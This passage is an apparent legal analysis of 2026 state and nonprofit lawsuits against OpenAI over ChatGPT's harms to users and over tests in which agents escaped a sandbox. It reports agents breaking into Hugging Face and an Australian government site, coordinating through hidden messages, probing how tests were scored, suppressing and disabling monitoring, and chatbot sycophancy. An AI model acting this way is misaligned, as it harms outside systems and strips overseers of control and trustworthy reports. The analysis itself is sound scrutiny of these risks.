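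Florida calls a wide range of OpenAI's statements false or misleading. OpenAI has described safety as "core to our mission" and told parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." Its advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman promoted one version as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida also objects to the chatbot's use of "I" and emotional language, which the state considers a false claim to have human characteristics.

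Some of these statements would be hard to prove false. Judges usually treat a boast like Altman's as "puffery", which reasonable customers don't take literally. The promise about teenagers is easier to challenge because people can check default settings. Florida alleges that the free version has no age check and that the parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts. OpenAI could still reply that the word "helps" commits it to very little.

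The alleged harms are much more serious than those in the Pieces case. According to Florida, ChatGPT discussed with Ikner how many deaths would bring a shooting national attention and, minutes before the attack, explained how to operate his handgun. Florida also cites suicides, addiction among teenagers, declining mental ability and court fines for lawyers who cited cases ChatGPT had invented. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

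Many of the people named in the complaint lived outside Florida, including in Texas, Maine and British Columbia. Their cases may help show that OpenAI knew about the dangers, but Florida can't recover damages for injuries to Canadians. Florida bases its claims about addiction and mental decline on studies of chatbot users in general. It would probably need an expert to estimate the effect on Floridians, as New Mexico did in its case against Meta.

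Florida wants damages, including punitive damages, and the profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the state's statute, a violation can be wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida says tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a judge counted one violation for each of 30,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $300 million.

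In June, Florida requested injunctions that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. None of them mentioned the development of new models.

### What each claim requires

The complaint has ten counts, four of them under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. They differ most in whether Florida must prove that ChatGPT injured anyone.

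| Claim (counts) | What Florida must prove | Must it prove that ChatGPT caused an injury? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair practices (I) | A practice that offends public policy and is unethical or substantially injures consumers | Yes, if it relies on substantial injury |
| Unconscionable practices (II) | Users had no meaningful choice and the terms were unreasonably one-sided | No |
| Deception (III) | A statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | No |
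| Children's data (IV) | OpenAI knowingly collected data from under-13s without the notice and consent that federal rules require | Probably not |
| Negligence and gross negligence (V, VI) | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care; for gross negligence, it consciously disregarded the danger | Yes |
| Strict liability for design and missing warnings (VII, VIII) | ChatGPT is a product, and its design or lack of warnings made it unreasonably dangerous | Yes, but Florida need not prove carelessness |
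| Fraudulent misrepresentation (IX, not against Altman) | OpenAI made a false statement about teenagers' safety, and people relied on it | Yes |
| Public nuisance (X) | Unreasonable conduct that harms public health or the community | Yes, to the public at large |

Suppose a 15-year-old in Orlando asks ChatGPT whether he can safely mix two drugs, gets a dangerous answer and ends up in hospital. To prove deception, Florida could rely on an advertisement that reassured his parents, without relying on his injury. To prove negligence, it would have to show that a careful developer would have blocked the answer, and that the boy took the drugs because of that answer. Under strict liability it wouldn't matter how careful OpenAI had been, but Florida would still have to show that ChatGPT's design was defective. The boy's illness alone would not establish a public nuisance.

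To prove fraud, a plaintiff ordinarily has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false. Florida alleges only that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, which is enough for a penalty under the consumer statute but may not be enough for fraud.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. After Florida opened a separate criminal investigation in the spring, the company called ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool used by hundreds of millions of people every day", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. It said it was continually strengthening its safeguards against people with harmful intentions.

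OpenAI's legal arguments are clearer in the private suits that victims and their families have brought in federal court. Its arguments include that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information it supplied, and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court again in November to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The two sides also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects the company (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

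The argument about factual information is fairly strong in Ikner's case, because a gun's manual explains how to fire it and most students know when the student union is busy. It is much weaker in the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly led over several weeks to the false belief that he had broken modern cryptography. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and that he bought one.

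The deception count is probably Florida's safest claim. If OpenAI persuades the state judge that ChatGPT isn't a product, Florida would lose the two strict-liability counts, but the consumer statute behind the deception count covers services as well as goods. Florida also wouldn't need to answer the point about third-party crime to win a penalty for misleading parents.

OpenAI first tried to move Florida's case to federal court. It argued that the suit raised questions of federal law because Florida cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parents' consent before a website collects data from children under 13. Florida replied that it cited the act only as evidence of unfairness under state law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

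Judge Cannon sent the case back to Highlands County. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that she also rejected "complete preemption", a rare doctrine that turns a state claim into a federal one. Her ruling settled which court would hear the case, but OpenAI can still argue there that federal law overrides particular claims.

### Florida's motion to stop new models

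On 28 September, soon after the case returned to Highlands County, Uthmeier asked the judge for a temporary injunction to close ChatGPT to minors in Florida and end features that prolong conversations. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval. The wording WLRN reported doesn't specify who the third party would be or what standard it would apply.

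The motion relies heavily on OpenAI's own words. Uthmeier cited the break-in at Hugging Face and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government website. He quoted Paul Christiano, the new member of the Foundation's board, on the "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control. He also quoted Altman, who had just told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. Uthmeier wrote that they had asked the government to restrain them.

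Altman's statements are useful evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence that it wanted this injunction, because it had been asking for rules that also covered its competitors. A judge can bind only the parties to the case, not its competitors, but a company usually can't excuse an unlawful practice by pointing out that others do the same. OpenAI's lawyers may now prefer its safety experts to say less in public, which would be unfortunate for everyone else.

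Uthmeier argues that an attorney general who sues under Florida's consumer statute needs only a "clear legal right" to the order, shown by likely success on the merits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. Musk had to argue irreparable harm when he sought a similar order in 2025. If the judge accepts Uthmeier's argument, Florida won't have to prove before trial that the next model would cause such harm.

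Florida would still have to explain why a consumer-protection case entitles it to this order. A temporary injunction usually gives a plaintiff an early version of relief it could win at trial, but the June complaint didn't ask for any limit on development. Florida's best answer is that it accused OpenAI of "designing, offering, and maintaining a dangerous product without adequate safety testing" and asked the court to stop every unlawful practice it had listed. That accusation and request would support an order to test a new model before offering it to Floridians. They are a poor basis for restricting a model that OpenAI trains in another state and may never sell, because the statute governs "trade or commerce", which it defines as activities such as advertising and distributing.

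Tom's Hardware doubts that an injunction would have force outside Florida, because the provision Uthmeier cites makes it "effective throughout the state". A judge who has authority over a company can sometimes control what it does elsewhere, but the legislature's wording suggests a narrower power here. The judge could avoid the problem by forbidding OpenAI to offer an untested model in Florida. OpenAI might then test the model for everyone, since a separate version for one state would be expensive, or it might launch the model later in Florida.

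OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". He also called for policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Because of the pause, OpenAI can argue that there is no emergency. Florida can answer that OpenAI alone decides when the pause ends, and that the injunction would require someone else to agree before training resumed. The motion was still pending on 12 November.

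### The subpoena and the October suits

Other states had moved more slowly. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbots, which flatter users or reinforce false beliefs. They cited at least six deaths and demanded better safeguards and testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

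In June 2026 OpenAI received a subpoena from 42 attorneys general. Unlike a letter, a subpoena is something the states can ask a judge to enforce. It doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the documents OpenAI hands over could show what its staff knew about flattery and delusions before the public did. The earlier letter may also matter in court, because it makes it harder for OpenAI to say it had no warning.

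On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each filed in its own state court, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). West Virginia filed in the circuit court in Mason County and named eight OpenAI entities, The Free Press Journal reported in *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. The attorneys general come from both parties. "We are not going to hold our breath," Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said of federal legislation.

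By suing separately, the states gave up the chance of a single ruling that would settle all their claims. Eight judges will apply eight sets of statutes, and a win in Iowa won't bind anyone in Idaho. But OpenAI has to defend itself in eight places at once, and if one state loses, the others can continue.

The claims resemble Florida's. The states allege that OpenAI broke their consumer-protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and that it created a public nuisance. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, a newer law that gives it a more specific basis for challenging the chatbot's design. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the chatbot. They also want the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Some want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly took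 unlawfully from minors.

OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for different age groups, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). It promised to keep improving measures such as parental controls and reminders to take a break, and offered to work with the states on "realistic" policies for the industry. These changes, like Character.AI's removal of open-ended chats for minors, could weaken the case for an injunction but wouldn't excuse earlier violations.

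### The request about self-improving models

The states that sued in October want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves, except where the company can ensure that such a model is aligned with human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays Reuters. This demand goes well beyond chatbots, and news reports attribute it to the states as a group without identifying which complaints contain it.

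The worry behind it is serious. A model that can redesign itself, or build a better successor, might change faster than people could check it, and a flaw in the first version could spread to later ones. But a court can grant the order only if the order is connected to a violation that the state has proved.

If OpenAI misled parents or released a chatbot without enough testing, the obvious remedies are to make it stop misleading them and to require more testing. These remedies have little to do with a model that no customer has used.

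Kansas has come closest to connecting self-improvement with a threat to its residents. Kobach's filing describes agents that accessed the internet without permission, hacked other companies and developed secret ways to communicate, according to RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so the harm came from OpenAI's own testing rather than a product someone had bought. Nuisance law therefore fits better than consumer protection law. Kansas would still have to show that such tests threaten people in Kansas, and that the danger comes from self-improvement rather than, say, a badly secured test environment.

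The states could also argue that a company that failed to prevent flattery in a chatbot should not let its models redesign themselves. OpenAI has admitted that an update to GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear, even when it hurts them, is misaligned in a modest but real way. This is a good argument to put to a legislature, but a court would have to treat a failure in one product as proof of danger in a different one.

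Judges sometimes allow orders that go further than the original violation, which lawyers call "fencing in". In 1965 the US Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) forbid Colgate-Palmolive to use faked demonstrations for any product, after the company had faked one for a shaving cream. But that order covered the same trick in the same kind of advertising. A ban on a type of AI research would be much less closely related to a misleading claim about teenagers.

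#### What "aligned" would mean in a court order

Even a judge who accepted the connection would have to decide which models the order covered. "Improve themselves" might cover only models that rewrite their own training code without human approval, or it might also cover models that help engineers write code for their successors. Florida's complaint uses similar words much more loosely, alleging that ChatGPT's default setting lets it "improve itself" from users' conversations. On that reading, the order could cover a routine update to ChatGPT.

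"Human values" is a worse standard because people disagree about what they want a chatbot to do. The suits provide an example, since explaining how to load a rifle is helpful to a hunter but frightening when the user is planning a school shooting. AI researchers often use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean roughly that a model pursues the goals its developers intended and doesn't deceive them or escape their control. A judge could adopt that definition, but it wouldn't settle whether the intended goals were good for the public.

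The judge would then need a way to check compliance. A developer can run a model through thousands of simulated tasks and count how often it exceeds its instructions. A model that behaves properly in 99.9% of 10,000 tasks still fails ten times, and one of those failures could be an attack on another company. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove compliance, because a model might recognise the tests and behave differently outside them.

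An order that used the word "ensure" would in practice be a ban, because no developer can currently guarantee how a self-improving model will behave in every situation. The Free Press Journal instead reported the demand as a requirement that OpenAI "show" its models are aligned. A company could meet that requirement by showing that a model had passed agreed tests. Some people would welcome a ban, but the states would do better to ask for one openly and defend it.

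#### Why judges reject vague orders

A company that disobeys an injunction can face heavy fines for contempt, so the order must make clear what the company may not do. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and the federal rules are similar. In 1967 the Supreme Court threw out contempt fines against a dockworkers' union because the trial judge had told it to comply with an arbitrator's award without saying what that required.

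The closest comparison is probably *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). The FTC had ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' data, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. A federal appeals court threw the order out. It reasoned that if the FTC accused LabMD of disobeying the order, each side's expert would disagree about what was reasonable, and the trial judge would end up designing the programme through repeated contempt hearings. Alignment with human values is a far less settled idea than "reasonable" data security, so an order requiring it would probably face the same objection.

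The states could reply that if OpenAI can't tell whether a model is aligned, it shouldn't be building the model and should bear the consequences of that uncertainty. But this is an argument for a licensing system, which a legislature could create, whereas a judge who created one under a general ban on deceptive practices would be reversing the burden of proof.

An order could deal with some of the same danger without using the word "aligned". After the LabMD decision, the FTC began to list particular safeguards in its orders and to strengthen the role of outside assessors. A judge who had found that OpenAI's testing endangered the public could require it to:

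- get a named employee's approval before a model changes its own training code
- keep complete records of what its agents do during training and tests
- let an outside evaluator run a fixed set of tests before each major training run
- report any escape from a test environment to the state within 48 hours.

A judge could use documents and testimony to check whether OpenAI had met each of these four tests, but OpenAI could meet them all and still build a dangerous model. The tests would also go out of date quickly, so the state would have to keep returning to court to change them.

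## California's suit over the testing of OpenAI's models

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco over tests that OpenAI had run in its own research environment. Mint described the case as the first that a state had brought over the cyberattacks that came out of those tests. Bonta doesn't have to show that any customer ever used a dangerous model. Florida and the eight states that followed it also asked judges to restrict how OpenAI develops new models, but their suits started from what ChatGPT had told its users.

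### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer networks. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some of them escaped, and from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and reached its servers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

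METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. It also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta can use that admission to show that the monitoring was missing, but he still has to show that better monitoring would have made a difference.

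### From a letter to a lawsuit

In August a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency and accountability, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI had "released" the model without adequate safeguards. The incident is legally unusual because the agents were being tested, not used by customers, and the word "released" obscures this.

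Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September and later served a subpoena, which the Los Angeles Times dates to September and IBTimes UK to October. He said then that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks, during testing as well as after release, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The lawsuit is based on the same idea.

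He now wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, but he was much less prescriptive a year earlier. When he and Kathy Jennings warned OpenAI about ChatGPT's effect on children in September 2025, he said of the necessary changes, "We leave it to them for the how," according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

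### The unfair competition claim

The first claim in the 31-page complaint, under the UCL, alleges deception in what OpenAI said about its precautions. According to California Attorney General Bonta, the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent damage outside, and ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta calls these statements misleading because OpenAI allegedly broke its own internal policies and continued testing when the evidence showed that its safeguards were too weak. His strongest evidence is probably that OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. The attack lasted two and a half days without anyone at the company noticing, which is hard to reconcile with constant oversight.

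OpenAI could reply that customers don't choose ChatGPT because of how the company tests unreleased models. California's Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered criticism of its Asian factories with letters to newspapers and universities, and a campaigner sued under the UCL, alleging that the letters were false. Nike said it was taking part in a public debate. The court held that the letters could count as commercial speech because Nike was describing its own operations to potential customers. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the letters were false. But the ruling helps Bonta, because a sandbox is part of how OpenAI makes its product, much as a factory is part of how Nike makes shoes. A business that connects OpenAI's agents to its network would also have good reason to care whether OpenAI can control them.

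OpenAI's past warnings are more awkward for the state. Bonta points out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The warnings help prove that OpenAI knew of the danger, but they make it harder to argue that the company hid it. Bonta would answer that the warnings were about AI in general and the assurances were about OpenAI's own precautions, so a reader could have believed both.

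Bonta calls it an unfair practice to develop and test dangerous models without enough containment or monitoring. He alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into its public products but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during experiments. That complaint is weak on its own, because if a model refuses to hack anything, testers learn little about what it could do once a criminal had got round the refusals. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI removed these safeguards without making its other protections good enough to compensate. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The complaint includes a June incident in which OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites.

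Under the unlawful branch, the state must show that OpenAI broke another law. The state alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation, IBTimes UK reported. The obvious statute is section 502 of California's Penal Code, on computer crime, but its main offences require a person to act "knowingly", and OpenAI says it didn't know. A judge would have to decide whether a company acts knowingly when its software does something without instructions. The question hardly arises in an ordinary hacking case, because the hacker wanted the program to break in.

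The state's easier route is to rely on public nuisance, which is itself unlawful, so if Bonta wins his second claim, he has probably won this part of the first. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, could also serve as the borrowed law if OpenAI broke its published safety framework, but the complaint's caption doesn't list it as a separate claim.

### The public nuisance claim

Bonta says governments, businesses and ordinary people who rely on internet-connected systems shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments". In effect, California's suit claims a new public right to use networked services without that danger. NPR reported that Bonta cites possible attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions.

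OpenAI can object that the reported incidents harmed almost nobody. None of them cut off a town's electricity or closed a hospital, and Hugging Face can bring its own lawsuit.

Bonta answers that the danger itself is the nuisance, and that people are already paying for extra security because of it. California's Civil Code gives him some support. Section 3480 says that a nuisance can be public even if the damage to individuals is "unequal", so it doesn't matter that Hugging Face was hit much harder than a family in Fresno. Courts have also sometimes treated explosives in a populated area as a nuisance before anything blew up. The comparison is imperfect because experts disagree about how likely the next escaped agent is to attack a hospital, whereas nobody disputes what dynamite does. But the state has better evidence than a forecast, because agents have already escaped repeatedly.

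The interference must also be unreasonable, which depends largely on what the judge weighs the harm against. The state weighs the potential harm against the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI would prefer to weigh it against the value of AI, or at least of testing, which lets a company find a dangerous ability before criminals do. It could also point to investment. According to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times, California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The state's comparison is fairer, because Bonta concedes in the complaint that AI has great benefits, and he is asking for safer tests, not an end to testing.

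### Lead paint and opioids

California has an unusually helpful precedent for bringing this kind of claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), ten cities and counties sued the makers of lead paint, which was still poisoning children in old houses decades after the companies had stopped selling it. The trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to find and remove the paint. The Court of Appeal upheld their liability, but only for homes built before 1951, because the evidence didn't show that they had promoted lead paint for indoor use after that. The companies eventually settled for $305 million.

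They had argued that a child's injury at home was a private matter. The appeal judges answered that housing is an essential community resource, like water or electricity, and that the public has a right to housing that doesn't poison children. The judges also stressed that an abatement fund removes a future hazard and doesn't compensate for past injuries. Bonta can adapt both points. Hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on computer networks, so a judge who regards housing as a shared resource could regard those networks as one too.

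Oklahoma's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in 2021, when it reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson for its part in the opioid crisis. The judges thought nuisance law had mostly dealt with crimes and the use of property, and they refused to extend it to the marketing of a lawful product. They reasoned that private injuries don't become the loss of a public right because many people suffer them, and that Johnson & Johnson had no control over its pills once it had sold them. They added that a manufacturer could otherwise be liable forever for anything people did with its products.

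Oklahoma's decision doesn't bind a judge in San Francisco, but OpenAI will probably use its reasoning. The first reason would help OpenAI most, because a break-in at one company's servers violates that company's rights, and 80 break-ins might be only 80 private wrongs. The other two reasons fit this case badly. Doctors' and patients' decisions came between Johnson & Johnson and the harm, whereas OpenAI chose the models, built the sandbox and could have switched the agents off. The argument about control is also weaker for OpenAI than for the paint companies, which had sold their paint to builders and homeowners long before the suit.

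*ConAgra* could weaken the state's case because it required actual knowledge of the harm. The plaintiffs had to prove that the companies had not only sold lead paint but promoted it for indoor use, actually knowing that it would harm children. Bonta says OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous", but he also says that it "ignored or missed" the warning signs, and a company that missed a sign didn't know what it meant. He could argue that the judges required actual knowledge because the plaintiffs blamed the paint makers for hazards in other people's houses, and that a company whose own operations cause the harm should be held to a stricter standard. I think most judges would find that persuasive, but no California appeal court has decided the question for AI.

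California's opioid litigation shows that *ConAgra* doesn't guarantee a win. In 2021 an Orange County judge rejected several local governments' nuisance claims against Johnson & Johnson and other drug makers because the governments had not proved that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. Bonta has a much shorter chain of cause and effect to prove, at least for the attack on Hugging Face.

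### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR noted that this is more than the company has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents".

IBTimes UK pointed out that those incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. "Loss of control" might cover both an agent that opened a forbidden web page for a minute and the agents that gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI's disclosure policy may also have raised the count. According to Mint, the company adopted a framework in September under which it would lean towards reporting incidents "even when significance is uncertain". The state will need to separate the serious incidents from the trivial ones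 before a judge can conclude much from the total.

Bonta says OpenAI has made that difficult by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. He also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reported, and his office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. The obstruction allegation supports the suit's two claims but isn't a separate claim. Bonta argues that OpenAI's secrecy is why nobody knows how large the risk is. That criticism is fair, but he still has to prove that the risk exists. The lawsuit gives him better tools for this than the subpoena did, because his lawyers can question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask the judge to penalise evasive answers.

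OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since July and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide standards.

He is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have both found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But Bonta may also act against other developers. In September he said his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

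Following industry practice is a weak legal defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court considered the case of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither had a working radio that could pick up weather warnings, and few tugs at the time did. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. That was a negligence case, but a judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing was reasonable could use the same logic.

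### Why Bonta left out charity law

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and the Civil Code's nuisance provision. Neither claim is based on charity law or the California memorandum, although the Foundation is a defendant and the memorandum covers safety at length. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta in May to revisit that deal, but he sued without reopening it.

Suing under the UCL and nuisance law lets Bonta concentrate on what happened in the sandbox. A charity claim would have required him to investigate what the Foundation's directors knew and why they acted as they did, probably under Delaware law and against a presumption in their favour. OpenAI could also have asked what his own office knew about the company's testing when it accepted the recapitalization in 2025.

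The choice also suggests that Bonta wants a rule for the industry. The complaint says that AI developers must act safely "like any business", and a ruling on those terms would apply to Anthropic, Google and Meta, none of which a charity controls. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, said he was watching whether AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that doesn't include charity law.

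The memorandum could still matter as evidence. California's courts have held that a company is liable under the UCL for another company's violation only if it took part in the unlawful practice or controlled it. Bonta therefore has to connect the Foundation to the PBC's tests, and according to the memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has authority over safety at the company. The Foundation could answer that the committee didn't supervise individual experiments. This might defeat the UCL claim, but it would raise the question, under charity law, of why a committee responsible for safety knew so little about the most dangerous tests.

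Because Bonta left charity law out of the suit, a win on these two claims wouldn't settle whether OpenAI's directors must put safety ahead of profit, and it would give the judge little reason to change who sits on the Foundation's board. Bonta could ask to add a charity claim later if documents from the case showed that the directors had ignored warnings.

### Counting the violations

The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the maximum is $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 in total. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March, so a penalty of that size would have little effect on its finances.

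The deception claim could produce a far larger figure, because the judge might count the people OpenAI misled. The table applies the maximum penalty to four ways of counting. The 300 days and 200,000 readers are illustrative assumptions.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each day a misleading statement stayed online | 300 | $750,000 | $1.5 million |
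| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian who read a misleading statement | 200,000 | $500 million | $1 billion |

California's courts have no single rule for counting violations. In the *Jayhill* case (1973), about people who sold encyclopedias door to door, the state's Supreme Court counted the customers who heard the false sales pitch rather than the separate lies in it. That method works well for doorstep sales but less well for mass advertising. In 1979 an appeal court declined to assume that every subscriber to a newspaper had seen the advertisements at issue. It allowed at least one violation for the publication, and more for people who had read the advertisement or responded to it. In a later case against the online shop Overstock, the trial judge counted violations by the day, and the penalty came to $6.8 million.

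The most useful recent example again involves Johnson & Johnson, this time over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million. In 2022 the Court of Appeal accepted the general method but cut the total to $302 million because the state had no evidence of what the company's representatives had said in one group of conversations.

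Bonta would face the same problem of proof, because he would need to identify the statements, show that they were likely to deceive, and estimate how many Californians saw them. OpenAI's website records could help with the estimate, but a technical post about sandboxes may have had few readers outside the industry. The maximum penalty is also unlikely. Under the UCL, judges must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines limits the amount.

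The state also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct. These would be hard to calculate, because nobody paid OpenAI to run the test that led to the attack.

### What a judge could order

The injunction matters more than the money, because even a billion-dollar penalty would not stop OpenAI from running the same test again the next day. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reported that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The order would apply during testing, when the harm in July began. That is long before a release and earlier than most product-safety law applies.

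Monitoring is much easier to write into an order than sandbox security. A judge can check whether someone was watching the agents on a particular night and had the authority to stop them. But a judge may not be able to tell whether a sandbox is secure until something escapes from it, and an order that only demanded security could be challenged as too vague to enforce, the objection that defeated the Federal Trade Commission in the LabMD case.

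If OpenAI deliberately disobeyed an injunction under the UCL, it could owe up to $6,000 for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A year of continuous violation could cost about $2.2 million, which is again small for OpenAI. The judge's power to punish contempt, and any regular reports the order required, would put more pressure on the company.

Unlike Florida, Bonta doesn't appear to have asked for a temporary order while the case continues. He would have a reasonable chance of getting one. Under a 1983 decision of California's Supreme Court, *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a government that is enforcing a statute which provides for injunctions must show that it will probably win. The judge then presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, although the defendant can try to rebut that. But Bonta would have to prove much of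 his case early, while he is still complaining that OpenAI hasn't given him the evidence.

The case had not moved beyond the complaint when Bonta promoted it in his newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court has ruled on either claim, and OpenAI has so far responded only in statements to the press. In court, it will probably first file a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss the case because OpenAI broke no law even if everything the state alleges is true. The demurrer would most naturally challenge the novel public right.

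If the case survives, OpenAI will say that an injunction is unnecessary because it has already strengthened its safeguards. Judges don't usually grant injunctions against conduct that has stopped and probably won't recur. Bonta can answer with OpenAI's later disclosures. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both findings, but they make it hard to argue that the danger ended in July.

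## The suit by four nonprofits to stop new frontier models

On 12 November 2026, four days before Bonta sued OpenAI, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop five companies from building anything more capable than their existing models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and the defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general when that state published its advisory on AI. He called it "patently illegal" to release products that a company knows are "unsafe in any respect", according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. The complaint makes a narrower argument than Platkin's statement, which is too broad legally because car makers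 and drug companies knowingly sell products that injure some people.

### What the nonprofits allege

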